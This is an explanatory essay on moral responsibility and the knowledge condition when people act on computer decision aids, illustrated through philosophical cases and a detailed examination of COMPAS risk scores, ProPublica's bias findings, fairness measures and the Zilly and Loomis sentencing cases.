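# Moral responsibility when computers inform decisions: how automation limits what people know about the consequences of their actions

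## What a person must know to be responsible for an outcome

Moral responsibility is the relation between a person and something she has done or brought about that makes it appropriate to praise or blame her for it. In everyday use, "responsibility" can also mean a duty, such as a parent's responsibility to feed a child, or mere causation, as when a loose roof tile is responsible for an injury. A woman who flips a switch and sets off an explosion is responsible for it in the causal sense, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* observes, it is doubtful that she deserves blame if she had no reason to expect an explosion.

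A person may offer ignorance as an excuse for an outcome, and computers have made that excuse harder to judge. Judges now receive scores that estimate whether a convict will offend again, doctors receive automated readings of scans, and personnel managers receive ranked lists of applicants. These systems are decision aids, which are computing systems that give a person information, a score, a warning or a recommendation and leave the decision to her. A decision aid may give her knowledge she would otherwise lack, but it may also hide what she needs to foresee and judge the results of acting on it. It is then unclear what anyone can fairly blame her for.

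### Three conditions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three conditions that most analyses of moral responsibility share. The person must have been causally connected to the outcome, which usually means that she had some control over events. She must have known the possible consequences of her action and been able to consider them. She must also have been free to act as she did, without coercion or another outside force determining her action.

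Computing complicates all three conditions for responsibility. An accident with a complex system usually has many contributors, including designers, managers, regulators and users, and it is hard to tell who is responsible for which part of the result. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. They have argued most about the freedom condition, because it raises the old dispute about free will and determinism. The knowledge condition long seemed easy by comparison. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), that has changed in the last twenty years or so, and some philosophers now think this condition alone is enough to put most ordinary blame in doubt.

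Under the knowledge condition, which philosophers mostly call the epistemic condition, a person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew, or was in a position to know, what she was doing and what would probably follow. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) illustrates this with a train that hits a car crossing the tracks illegally. The train conductor helps cause the driver's death, but hardly anyone would hold him responsible, because he "could not have known".

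### What the knowledge has to be about

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the epistemic condition for moral responsibility, John presses a button on a wall. The button starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing still, and she falls and breaks an arm. The entry uses this one case to examine what John would have to be aware of for the injury to be his fault.

To be responsible for an outcome, a person must know what he is doing. Suppose a man presses a button that controls a treadmill, and Mary, who is on it, is hurt. Blame seems out of place if he took the button for a light switch or did not know that Mary was on the treadmill. But one act can be described in many ways. *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) describes a woman who flips a switch to turn on the light and, through circumstances she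 could not have foreseen, electrocutes her neighbour. Flipping the switch, turning on the light and electrocuting the neighbour are the same action. She knows that she is flipping a switch but cannot know that she is electrocuting anyone, so she may be responsible for the first and not directly responsible for the second. We therefore have to specify a description of the act before we can settle whether someone is responsible for it. Similarly, a manager who turns down an applicant may know that he is rejecting her but not that he is discriminating against her.

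John would also have to be aware of the consequences, but philosophers differ over how exact this awareness must be. On a strict view, he must have believed that Mary would or might break her arm, while on a looser view he need only have believed that somebody might get hurt. Under most versions of the requirement, the harm need only have been reasonably foreseeable, so John is not excused merely because the thought never crossed his mind. On the looser view, someone who relies on a fallible machine might meet this requirement just by knowing that the machine sometimes errs and that its errors hurt people.

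Philosophers also disagree about what John must know about the moral significance of his act. Some require him to believe that it is wrong. Others require only that he be aware of the features that make it wrong, in this case that it will hurt Mary, even if he sees nothing wrong with hurting people. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* mentions a weaker requirement, that he be able to become aware of those features. On some accounts, John must also have believed that he had a permissible alternative, such as leaving the button alone. Neil Levy defends this requirement, but Carolina Sartorio argues that a person can deserve blame for a wrong she believed was unavoidable, as long as that belief did not interfere with her deliberation about whether to commit it.

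Responsibility requires slightly less than knowledge. The philosopher Gideon Rosen imagines a man, Dorfman, who poisons his wife with arsenic from a chemist notorious for selling sugar as arsenic. This time the powder happens to be genuine. Because Dorfman had poor grounds for his belief, he did not strictly know that he was giving her poison, but that does not excuse him. Many philosophers conclude that true belief is enough, though others require reasonable belief.

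Beckers restates the condition in terms of probability. Suppose that a person does *a*, that an outcome *o* follows, and that *a′* is something else she could have done. The probabilities that count are her own, as they stood before she acted. If she thought that *a′* would have made the outcome less likely, that is, if

Pr(*o* | *a′*) < Pr(*o* | *a*),

then she believed she could do better, and the outcome is on her account if her action caused it. Where no alternative would have made the outcome less likely, Beckers also asks whether some alternative would have made it less likely that she was the cause. He wants the definition to cover cases like that of two assassins whose bullets pierce the victim's heart at exactly the same moment. Neither could have saved the victim, and each is plainly responsible. Beckers has AI systems in mind as the agents, but the definition fits a human agent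 equally well. For a person with a decision aid the interesting quantity is Pr(*o* | *a*), since the whole purpose of a score or a warning is to change her estimate of it.

### Earlier faults, and three senses of "responsible"

The formula takes a person's beliefs as given, but people are sometimes at fault for their false beliefs. Suppose that John mistook the button for a light switch only because he had thrown away the booklet his employer gave him and walked past a sign that read "Caution: activates treadmill". Most philosophers would still hold him responsible. They distinguish direct responsibility for an act done with the needed knowledge and control from indirect responsibility for a later outcome that results from an earlier fault, such as failing to find something out. John would be directly responsible for Mary's fall if he had known what the button did, seen her and pressed it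 anyway, but since he mistook it for a light switch, he is at most indirectly responsible.

Sartorio states the link between the two as a principle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral responsibility quotes: if an agent is responsible for X, X causes Y, and the relevant conditions about knowledge hold, she is also responsible for Y. The knowledge condition therefore applies at the earlier point too, and we must ask whether John realised, or should have realised, that throwing the booklet away might lead to an accident. Philosophers have long disputed how far back one may look for a fault and what the person must have known at that point.

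"Responsible" also has more than one meaning even when the subject is plainly moral. Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, distinguishes three conceptions. A person is accountable for an act if it would be fitting to blame or praise them for it. If a manager knowingly rejects a woman because she is Black, for example, she may justly resent him. An act or attitude is attributable to a person if it expresses their own values or judgement. A man's cruelty can be attributable to him because it shows what he cares about, even if his wretched childhood makes others hesitate to blame him. A person is answerable for something if others can sensibly demand their reasons for it. A judge is answerable for choosing a long sentence, for example, but a man is not answerable for his height.

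The example of height comes from Smith (2012), *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply to a paper with the same main title. Smith denies that there are three kinds of responsibility and holds that answerability is the only one. On this view, accountability is answerability where somebody has broken a moral obligation to others, and attributability on its own is not a form of responsibility. Even so, asking someone for reasons is different in practice from blaming them. A rejected applicant can ask a manager who followed a computer's ranking for his reasons, and he may have nothing to offer except the ranking, but whether she may also blame him is a separate question. Baum and colleagues concentrate on blame because a victim of discrimination may reasonably want more than an explanation and an expression of regret.

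### Matthias's argument about learning machines

A responsibility gap occurs when it seems that someone should answer for a harm, but nobody meets the conditions for responsibility. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that machines that learn make such gaps increasingly common.

He starts from the principle that there is no responsibility without control. He counts knowledge as part of control, so the agent must know the particular facts surrounding her action and be able to choose freely among alternatives based on those facts. Most philosophers treat knowledge and control as separate conditions, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* lists several who do not. The principle is easy to apply to ordinary machines. The operating manual specifies what the device will do, and so transfers control of it from the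 manufacturer to the operator. A man who burns down his house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects a candle to explode.

Responsibility shrinks as control shrinks. Suppose a NASA technician steers a vehicle on Mars by radio, with signals that take twenty minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody would blame the technician or anyone else, and society would bear the cost. Now suppose the vehicle steers itself, using stored images of the ground it has crossed and estimates of how easy each crossing was, and these records lead it to drive into a hole. The operator gave no command. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was appropriate and correctly written, and that the data that led the vehicle into the hole came from Mars and were never in the program.

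Matthias argues that a programmer who writes every instruction can inspect, explain and correct the result, but a neural network contains numerical weights instead of instructions, so people can find out what it has learned only by testing it. A system that keeps learning while in use may change after any test, and it will make errors because it improves by trial and error. In one of his examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so he misses a meeting and a good deal of money is lost. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach an optimum in the long run, yet have no way of predicting that particular wait. According to Matthias, statistics about lifts in general do not help either, since they do not rule out a given error. This last step is open to doubt, because people do take blame for harms that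 they foresaw only as a risk.

Matthias argues that human supervision does not always solve this problem. He considers a system that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images, intended for rural areas without an experienced pathologist. If experts were available to verify every diagnosis, nobody would need the system. In other cases, the machine works too fast to supervise or has information that the supervisor lacks. Matthias also does not expect society to give up such machines. If he is right, people must either accept the responsibility gap or blame someone for behaviour that she could neither predict nor control, which he regards as unjust.

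### When a person decides on a machine's advice

When a computer only aids a decision, the person Matthias thought unavailable is present. She sees the output, can reject it, and makes the decision herself. Baum and colleagues think this is often the best way to keep someone responsible. A human decision-maker is at least a plausible candidate for responsibility, whereas nobody is directly responsible for an individual decision that a system makes alone. Indirect responsibility for such a decision is hard to assign to developers or buyers, who may have tested the system carefully and still been unable to foresee a particular harmful output.

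She has control but may lack knowledge. Matthias's remark about supervision also applies to her: a person can hardly check a machine that has information she does not have.

Baum and colleagues illustrate this with Herbert, a personnel manager, and April, a Black applicant. The company's hiring system recommends rejecting April because it is biased against Black women. Herbert follows the recommendation, justifiably believing that the system has no such fault because it is officially accredited. He knows that he is rejecting April but is in no position to know that he is discriminating against her, so he is not directly responsible for the discrimination. He is not indirectly responsible either, because his ignorance is not his fault. April therefore has nobody to blame, even though a person made the decision and had full authority to decide otherwise.

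In a fuller version of the story, Herbert reads the applications himself and ranks April among the best three, but the system leaves her off its list of three. She has excellent grades, work experience abroad and a useful foreign language, which are good but not conclusive reasons for his ranking. The system may be biased, or it may have detected that people with this combination of qualifications tend to move on quickly to better jobs. Herbert cannot tell which, so he may wrong April by following the system or harm his company by overruling it, and either choice is arbitrary. Baum and colleagues argue that even if such disagreements are rare, they are the only cases where the advice could improve the decision, since it changes nothing when manager and system agree.

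The two stories rely on many assumptions. Baum and colleagues concede that Herbert could decide sensibly if he knew whether the system's record was better or worse than his own, but add that the records may be equally good and that success in hiring is hard to measure. In the fuller version, he also knows that such systems can have hidden biases, and on the looser view of foresight, this might be enough to make him responsible for the consequences. It is an empirical question how many real users are in as bad a position as Herbert.

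Computers help many people foresee the consequences of their actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on computing gives the examples of programs that find patterns in data sets too large for analysts to work through by hand, and remote-controlled robots that let soldiers and rescue workers look around the next corner before they go there. Users who gain foresight this way also lose ignorance as an excuse. An officer who orders fire on a building he cannot see into may plead that he did not know a family was inside, but he cannot plead this if he has a camera feed from the room.

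The same technology can also limit what its users know. They see a small part of what the computer does and usually only partly understand the assumptions and models behind its output. Some companies keep their methods secret, and some methods are too complex for anyone to follow. This makes it hard for users to judge whether the output is valid and whether it is relevant to the case in front of them. Baum and colleagues describe a system that makes the best possible recommendation given its data, and a decision-maker who has further facts which, together with those data, would show the recommendation to be terrible. Because she cannot see what the system relied on, she never combines her facts with its data, and it seems wrong to hold her responsible for the bad decision.

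Judges in several US states have received scores from risk assessment tools such as COMPAS for sentencing or parole decisions. COMPAS estimates how likely a defendant is to offend again, which may tell a judge something she could not have worked out alone. But a 2016 investigation, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, found that judges did not fully understand how the program calculated this estimate, in part because the method was proprietary.

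## How a COMPAS score is made and what it leaves out

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Northpointe, a company now trading as equivant, developed it in 1998 to help prisons, parole boards and probation offices decide how closely to supervise people and what treatment to offer them. New York's probation agency, DPCA, described its own version as "primarily a supervision tool". Courts also adopted COMPAS. Broward County in Florida used the scores mainly to decide who should wait in jail for trial. Since 2014, probation agents in Michigan have completed an assessment with every presentence report, the background report that a judge reads before passing sentence. In the Loomis case, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider the scores at sentencing, with cautions. Much of the published detail about these uses dates from the 2010s,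 but *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, still names COMPAS as a prominent example of the tools in use in the United States.

### From questionnaire to raw score

Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) presents a hypothetical 51-year-old man whom police first arrested at 33. His record contains two arrests for misdemeanour assault and one each for domestic violence, a violent property offence and a weapons offence. He has never broken the conditions of supervision. The guide gives him a middling score for problems with work and education but then describes him as having no such problems.

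An assessment starts with a questionnaire, which staff complete partly from the person's own answers and partly from criminal records. *Machine Bias*, the 2016 ProPublica article that made COMPAS widely known, put the number of questions at 137. One question is how hard the person finds it to get a job above the minimum wage. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant objected that most of the 137 items measure needs, such as treatment for drug use, and play no part in the risk score. The guide's tables list 28 items for the risk of violence and 25 for the risk of general reoffending. Someone who has read the whole questionnaire therefore still does not know which answers counted toward the risk scores.

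Some of the answers may also be wrong, because people type them in by hand. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) cites documented cases in which a mistake in the criminal history produced a wrong score. The paper also reports that many defendants in Broward County had long criminal records and low scores. The researchers could not tell whether these scores were errors, because nobody outside the company can repeat the calculation.

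The software groups the answers into scales, such as history of violence, and then adds the scales up with different weights. For the risk of violence, the formula is

violence score = −*w*₁ (age) − *w*₂ (age at first arrest) + *w*₃ (history of violence) + *w*₄ (work and education problems) + *w*₅ (history of noncompliance).

The guide prints this formula with the letter *w* in place of each weight. Northpointe set the weights according to how strongly each item went with new violent offences in its study data, but it has not published them. The man in the example is in the top tenth for history of violence, yet he scores only 3 out of 10 for predicted violence, mostly because the formula gives so much weight to his age and his late first arrest. If he were 25 and police had first arrested him at 16, he would score 8. A young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a record of failing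 supervision can get a high violence score without any arrest for violence, though someone who sees the score may assume a violent past. A judge who regards youth as a reason for leniency would want to know that it raises the score.

The formula leaves out the offence that has brought the person to court. Northpointe found that this offence did not help predict violence in general. It does help predict domestic and sexual assault, for which the guide recommends separate tools.

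Rudin and colleagues tried to estimate how much age affects the score. They took the lowest raw scores at each age in the Broward data and reasoned that these belonged to people with no earlier arrests and the lowest-risk answers to everything else. These scores fall steeply with age among the young and more slowly later, whereas the formula implies that every year of age lowers the score by the same amount. On the curve they fitted, a man of 25 has a raw score for violence about 1.3 points higher than a man of 51 who is otherwise the same. In the guide's main table for turning raw scores into ranks, 1.3 points is roughly the distance from rank 3 to rank 8, so age alone could account for most of the jump in Northpointe's example. This estimate rests on assumptions that only the company could check.

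### From raw score to a word in a report

The raw score means little by itself. In Northpointe's comparison group, the violence scores ran from −4.06 to 1.85. The software therefore converts each score into a rank from 1 to 10, called a decile. To set the ranks, Northpointe sorted the group's scores from lowest to highest and divided them into ten roughly equal parts. The man with rank 3 scored above about 20% of the group and below about 70% of it. His rank does not mean that he has a 30% chance of committing violence.

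A person's rank depends on who is in the comparison group. The standard group consists of 7,381 assessments from 2004 and 2005, which came from prisons, jails, parole agencies and probation offices in six states. By default the software compares men with men and women with women, but each agency may choose a narrower group, such as men on probation. *Comparison of CORE Norm Groups*, a draft memo on Wisconsin's prisons and probation service, reports that the state's probationers tended to score lower than the standard group and its prisoners higher, because the standard group mixes the two. The same answers would therefore give a probationer a lower rank in the standard group than among other Wisconsin probationers. The memo recommends using Wisconsin's own offenders as the comparison group in future. Northpointe's guide also cautions that a low rank in a very violent comparison group need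 not mean a low risk of violence.

Ranks 1 to 4 are then labelled "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". Because the cut-offs are positions in a ranking, about three in ten members of the comparison group are labelled "high" risk, regardless of how many of them go on to offend. The labels also vary between scales. On the scale for drug and alcohol problems, ranks of 5 and above are labelled "highly probable".

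A sample results page from Northpointe displays the scores as bars on a line from 1 to 10. But according to the Michigan Department of Corrections' *Administration and Use of COMPAS in the Presentence Investigation Report* (2017), the state calculates the ranks and reports risk only as low, medium or high. The man in the example would appear as "low", just like someone with a rank of 1.

The word "risk" also doesn't specify which event is being predicted. Northpointe built its general scale to predict a new misdemeanour or felony within two years. In Michigan the predicted event is an arrest for a felony within three years. Studies of the tool mostly count arrests, though some count convictions. Arrests are an imperfect record of crime, since many offenders are never caught and police sometimes arrest innocent people. Northpointe's scale for defendants awaiting trial, for example, was developed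 in Kent County, Michigan, and Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet* (2019) notes that felonies that unsupervised defendants committed outside the county may have gone undetected.

This process gives the judge a one-word rating. It does not give her the probability that the defendant will commit a violent offence if she releases him, which she needs to foresee the consequences of her decision. Northpointe describes its scales as a way to identify groups of high-risk offenders, "not a particular high-risk individual". The company expected staff to disagree with the score in about 10% of cases, where there are circumstances the program cannot take into account, and encouraged them to override it.

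### Secrecy, complexity and statistical training

People call a system opaque when its users cannot see how it reaches its output. The cause may be secrecy, complexity, or the users' lack of training. All three contribute to the opacity of COMPAS, but they hide different things.

When ProPublica was preparing its article, Northpointe gave it the basics of the formula, including that education and employment count, but withheld the specific calculations as proprietary. Without knowing how the factors are weighted, a defendant who suspects that his score is wrong cannot recalculate it.

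The complexity of COMPAS hides much less. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that attempts to reconstruct COMPAS suggest it is close to a linear additive model, in which each factor raises or lowers the score independently of the others. Rudin and colleagues also believe the model is additive, and disagree only that the score depends linearly on age. Anyone with the weights and a calculator could follow a formula like this. It has little in common with the neural networks that worried Matthias. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could identify only one risk tool in use that relies on advanced machine learning, a system at Pennsylvania's parole board that combines many decision trees.

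COMPAS is still complicated in that it has many inputs, which makes a typing error hard to find. Rudin and colleagues doubt that this complexity improves its predictions. They cite several studies in which simple models, using little more than age and the number of past crimes, predicted reoffending as well as much more elaborate ones. A judge could memorise such a model. Northpointe understandably wants to protect years of research, but if public models do equally well, the courts gain little accuracy by using a secret one.

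Judges can look up what the ranks and labels mean in Northpointe's guide, which explains the comparison groups and lists the cut-offs. A judge who takes an 8 for an 80% chance lacks statistical training or has not read the guide, and publishing the weights would not correct her mistake. Under the knowledge condition, not knowing what a defendant's rank means is harder to excuse than not knowing how heavily COMPAS weighed his age, because no judge can find out that weight.

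### What happened to people with each label

A judge could also ask how often the labels have turned out to be right. The best-known answer is still the set of counts ProPublica published for Broward County in 2016. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how the reporters obtained the scores of people assessed in 2013 and 2014, kept those scored before trial, and searched public records for new arrests up to April 2016. They ignored traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date, and treated "medium" and "high" as a single category because Northpointe had written in its guide that supervision agencies take more interest in both than in low scores. The table gives their results after two years.

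| Label and outcome | All defendants | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium or high, new arrest | 2,035 | 1,369 | 505 |
| Medium or high, no new arrest | 1,282 | 805 | 349 |
| Low, new arrest | 1,216 | 532 | 461 |
| Low, no new arrest | 2,681 | 990 | 1,139 |

Of the 3,317 people with a medium or high label, 2,035 (61%) had a new arrest within two years. This share is called the positive predictive value. Among people with a low label, 31% had a new arrest. The labels are informative, since people with the higher labels were about twice as likely to have a new arrest, but a judge who treated them as forecasts of each person's behavior would often have been wrong.

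ProPublica's figures for new arrests were probably too high. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a mistake in how the reporters assembled their data. People scored after 1 April 2014 could not be observed for a full two years, so they should all have been left out. ProPublica left out those with no new arrest but kept 998 who had one. Without them, the share of defendants with a new arrest within two years drops from 45.1% to 36.2%. Barenstein found that this correction changes the predictive values but hardly affects the error rates. If the error rates stay as ProPublica counted them, about 52% of people labelled medium or high risk had a new arrest, instead of 61%, as did about 24% of those labelled low risk.

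The same label also corresponded to different risks for women and men. Among people labeled high risk, 47.5% of women were arrested again within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. Northpointe sold a version for women, but Broward County did not use it. Predictions of violence were much less accurate than predictions of reoffending in general, and ProPublica found the violence predictions correct only 20% of the time.

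The famous result is a difference in false positive rates, meaning the share of people with no new arrest whom the tool had flagged. Among defendants with no new arrest, 805 of 1,795 Black defendants (45%) had a medium or high label, compared with 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23%). The opposite error was more common for white defendants. Among defendants with a new arrest, 48% of white defendants had a low label, compared with 28% of Black defendants. When ProPublica counted only "high" as a flag, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly flagged. Barenstein's correction does not change the false positive rates, because he removed only people with a new arrest.

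Nobody could guess any of this from one defendant's report, because a pattern of errors shows up only when someone follows thousands of people and counts how often their scores were wrong.

### Two measures of fairness

Northpointe, now called equivant, rejected the charge of racial bias outright in its *Response to ProPublica*. According to the Michigan Department of Corrections' summary, the company argued that ProPublica's measures ignored the different rearrest rates of Black and white defendants, and that the scales are equally accurate for both when the right measures are used. ProPublica's own table gives this some support. Among defendants labelled medium or high risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants were arrested again, so a judge who saw that label could expect a similar rearrest rate in either group.

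Both sides had their numbers right. To see how this is possible, suppose there are two groups of 200 people each. In group A, 100 people will be arrested again, and in group B, 40 will. In each group, a tool flags 60% of the people who will be arrested again, and 60% of its flags are correct.

In group A, the tool flags 100 people, 60 correctly and 40 wrongly. Group A has 100 people who will have no new arrest, so its false positive rate is 40%. In group B, the tool flags 40 people, 24 correctly and 16 wrongly. Group B has 160 people who will have no new arrest, so its false positive rate is 10%. In both groups 60% of flags are correct, but a person who will have no new arrest is four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B.

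One could raise the false positive rate in group B to 40% by flagging 64 people there who will have no new arrest, instead of 16. But then only 24 of the 88 flags in group B would be correct, or 27%, and flags would no longer be equally reliable in both groups. One could instead cut the flags in group A to 25, with 15 correct and 10 wrong. Both the false positive rate and the share of correct flags would then be equal across the groups, but the tool would miss 85 of the 100 people in group A who will have a new arrest, compared with 16 of 40 in group B.

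The general relation is

false positive rate = *s* × *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v*,

where *p* is the share of the group with a new arrest, *v* is the predictive value, and *s* is the share of people with a new arrest whom the tool flagged. If *v* and *s* are the same for two groups and *p* is not, the false positive rates must differ, unless every flag is correct. Barenstein credits Chouldechova and Kleinberg and colleagues with showing that several popular fairness goals conflict in this way. In ProPublica's counts *p* was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Replacing COMPAS with a different imperfect tool would not have removed the conflict.

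Choosing between predictive value and the false positive rate takes more than mathematics. A judge knows the label and wants to know the outcome, so predictive value bears on what she can foresee. The false positive rate matters more to a defendant who would not have offended and wants to know how likely he was to get a bad label anyway. Both measures also rely on arrests to determine who reoffended. If police arrest Black people more readily than white people for the same conduct, part of the difference in rearrest rates comes from policing, and a label that predicts arrest equally well for both groups would predict crime less well for Black defendants.

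ProPublica also reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a medium or high label, even after allowing for age, sex, past crimes and later arrests. This claim is easier to challenge. Rudin and colleagues reply that the analysis mishandled age, and that once they subtract their estimated age curve, the scores do not necessarily depend on race. They describe ProPublica's model as linear in age, although ProPublica sorted defendants into three age bands. But broad bands can also miss a steep curve, and Black defendants in American data tend to be younger. The dispute does not affect the claim about false positive rates, which rests on counting alone.

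### How accurate risk tools are

Researchers usually report accuracy as the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen person who had a new arrest was given a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Tossing a coin would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect tool would give 1. Researchers prefer the AUC to the share of correct predictions because that share can mislead. If only 5% of people reoffend, a tool that always predicts "no" is right 95% of the time.

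On a closely related measure of accuracy, ProPublica found that COMPAS scored 0.664 in Broward County with the ten ranks and 0.636 with the three labels, so a reader who gets only the label loses some of the tool's modest accuracy. Northpointe had reported 0.68 in its own earlier study. In its guide, the company lists results between 0.65 and 0.74 from Michigan, New York and California, and calls anything from 0.70 to 0.75 "moderate to strong". New York's criminal justice agency, DCJS, later studied 16,303 people who began probation in 2009 and found that the rearrest rate rose with every rank.

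Systematic reviews have found COMPAS to be similar in quality to other risk assessment tools. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2021 review of six pretrial tools, including COMPAS, which had AUC values from 0.64 to 0.73. A 2022 review of nine tools used in sentencing found values from 0.42, which is worse than chance, to 0.82. In studies with more than 500 people the range was 0.57 to 0.75, which suggests that some of the extreme results came from small samples. An older analysis of 68 studies in thirteen countries reported averages of 0.66 for offending in general and 0.72 for violent offending. These tools do better than chance, but when they compare a person who reoffends with one who does not, they rank the wrong person higher roughly three times in ten.

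A judge most needs to know whether a tool's risk estimates are accurate, and even a good AUC does not show this. AUC measures whether a tool ranks people in the right order, and a tool can do that while greatly overestimating everyone's risk. To test the estimates, researchers have to check calibration, meaning that about 10% of the people given a 10% risk do reoffend. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, very few validation studies report calibration, so a judge who asked what probability a "high" label represented in her own court might find that nobody had published it.

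## What judges understand about risk scores and what they do with them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on computing claims that judges did not fully understand COMPAS and still based their sentences on its suggestions. The entry cites ProPublica's investigation, which supports only part of this claim.

### What ProPublica reported about judges

ProPublica's reporters compared risk scores with later arrests, followed several defendants' cases and interviewed a few of the people involved, but they did not survey judges or test what they knew. Northpointe kept the weights secret from every judge. But a judge can read a score correctly without knowing the weights, much as a nurse can use a thermometer without knowing how it works, provided she knows how far to trust it.

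The encyclopedia's claim also treats two kinds of court as one. The scores that ProPublica checked against arrest records came from Broward County, where judges saw them before trial. A sheriff's official there told the reporters that the county does not use the scores in sentencing because the risk factors have no bearing on a sentence. The sentencing cases came from Wisconsin, where the Department of Corrections attached a COMPAS assessment to the presentence report of anyone convicted of a felony. Wisconsin had not yet finished a statistical study of the tool, so nobody knew whether Broward's error rates applied there. A judge at a bail hearing mainly needs to predict what the defendant will do before trial, whereas a judge passing sentence must also consider how much punishment the crime deserves.

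The Broward sheriff's office adopted COMPAS in 2008 to relieve a crowded jail without building another. John Hurley, the judge who oversaw most of the release hearings, said the scores had helped him when he was new. With experience he came to prefer his own judgement, and he told ProPublica, "I haven't relied on COMPAS in a couple years." He relied instead on the person's record, the type of crime, ties to the community and any missed court dates.

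Hurley's account is hard to verify. ProPublica found that people with higher scores spent slightly longer in jail before trial, but they may also have been poorer and less able to pay a bond. In one of Hurley's cases, two 18-year-old women had taken a child's bicycle and scooter. COMPAS rated one high risk and the other medium, and Hurley raised each bond from the recommended $0 to $1,000. He later said he did not remember the case or whether the scores had influenced him.

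### Paul Zilly

Paul Zilly's case is the clearest example of a risk score changing a sentence. Zilly, a construction worker in Barron County, Wisconsin, had stolen a push lawnmower and some tools. At his sentencing in February 2013, the prosecutor recommended a year in county jail followed by supervision, and Zilly's lawyer had agreed. Judge James Babler had seen the COMPAS scores, which put Zilly at high risk of future violence and medium risk of reoffending in general. Babler said the risk assessment was "about as bad as it could be". He rejected the deal and imposed two years in state prison and three years of supervision.

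Babler's remark suggests that he misread the assessment. One of the two ratings was only medium, so the assessment could have been worse, and a high violence rating does not necessarily mean that the defendant has been violent before.

On appeal, Zilly's public defender had Tim Brennan, a co-founder of Northpointe, testify. Brennan said he had not designed COMPAS for sentencing and had at first wanted to stay away from the courts, though he had gradually softened on this. He also disliked the idea of a judge basing a decision on COMPAS alone. Babler then cut the prison term to 18 months and said he would probably have given Zilly that sentence in the first place without COMPAS.

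By Babler's estimate, the score added six months to the sentence. He would have gone beyond the recommended year in jail anyway, so the score explains only part of the gap between the plea deal and the sentence. According to ProPublica, Brennan testified about the tool's purpose. Babler apparently changed his mind without learning anything about its weights, which suggests that he had lacked more basic knowledge, and that someone could have given it to him before the sentencing.

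### State v. Loomis

Eric Loomis brought the question to Wisconsin's Supreme Court. Prosecutors believed he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied this and pleaded guilty only to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Under the plea agreement, the judge could still consider the other charges at sentencing. COMPAS rated Loomis high risk on all three of its scales.

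Loomis's presentence report included a warning that risk scores are not meant to determine how severe a sentence is or whether an offender goes to prison. The prosecutor still cited the scores as factors in choosing the sentence. Judge Scott Horne then ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record under supervision and the risk assessment. He sentenced Loomis to six years of confinement and five of supervision.

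Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that the use of COMPAS had violated his right to due process in three ways: he could not check the score's accuracy because its calculation was secret, the score was based on data about groups although he was entitled to an individual sentence, and it took his sex into account. David Thompson, an expert witness for the defence, testified that courts have very little information about how COMPAS works. He said a judge did not know whether the tool compared a defendant with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

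Horne replied that he had used the score only to corroborate what he already believed, and that the sentence would have been exactly the same without it. Babler said the opposite about Zilly. Neither statement is strong evidence, because a judge cannot rerun his decision without the score. Horne also made his statement while defending the sentence against a challenge.

The court upheld the sentence in July 2016. Writing for the majority in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, Bradley (2016) held that a judge may consider a COMPAS score within limits. She may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. It may help her assess whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community, but it may not be the determining factor. She must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

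On accuracy, Bradley pointed out that Loomis and the judge had seen the same report and that Loomis could check the answers in it. The report listed 21 questions with their answers, which included twelve earlier arrests, four new charges or arrests while on probation and at least five returns to custody while on parole. But a defendant who confirms every answer still cannot tell whether the program combined them sensibly. The secrecy also kept the lawyers on both sides from proving how COMPAS used sex. The state believed that it compared men with other men, while Loomis argued that it treated being male as a cause of crime. Bradley decided that using sex was acceptable in either case because it makes the predictions more accurate.

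The requirement of independent support is harder to satisfy than it looks, because judges already consider criminal history and, as Bradley notes, COMPAS risk scores rest largely on it. Horne said that Loomis's history pointed to a high risk and that the score reinforced this. To some extent he was counting the same arrests and failures on supervision twice. A judge can correct for this only if she knows what went into the score and roughly how much each part counted.

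Chief Justice Patience Roggensack and Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote separately. Roggensack worried that the majority had used "consider" and "rely" interchangeably. In her view, a judge may weigh a score with other factors but may not depend on it. Abrahamson wrote that the court's own "lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem". At the hearing, the justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how the tool worked and got few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief on the tool's history and accuracy, but the court refused it over Abrahamson's dissent. "The court needed all the help it could get," she wrote. She would have required every judge who considers a score to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record.

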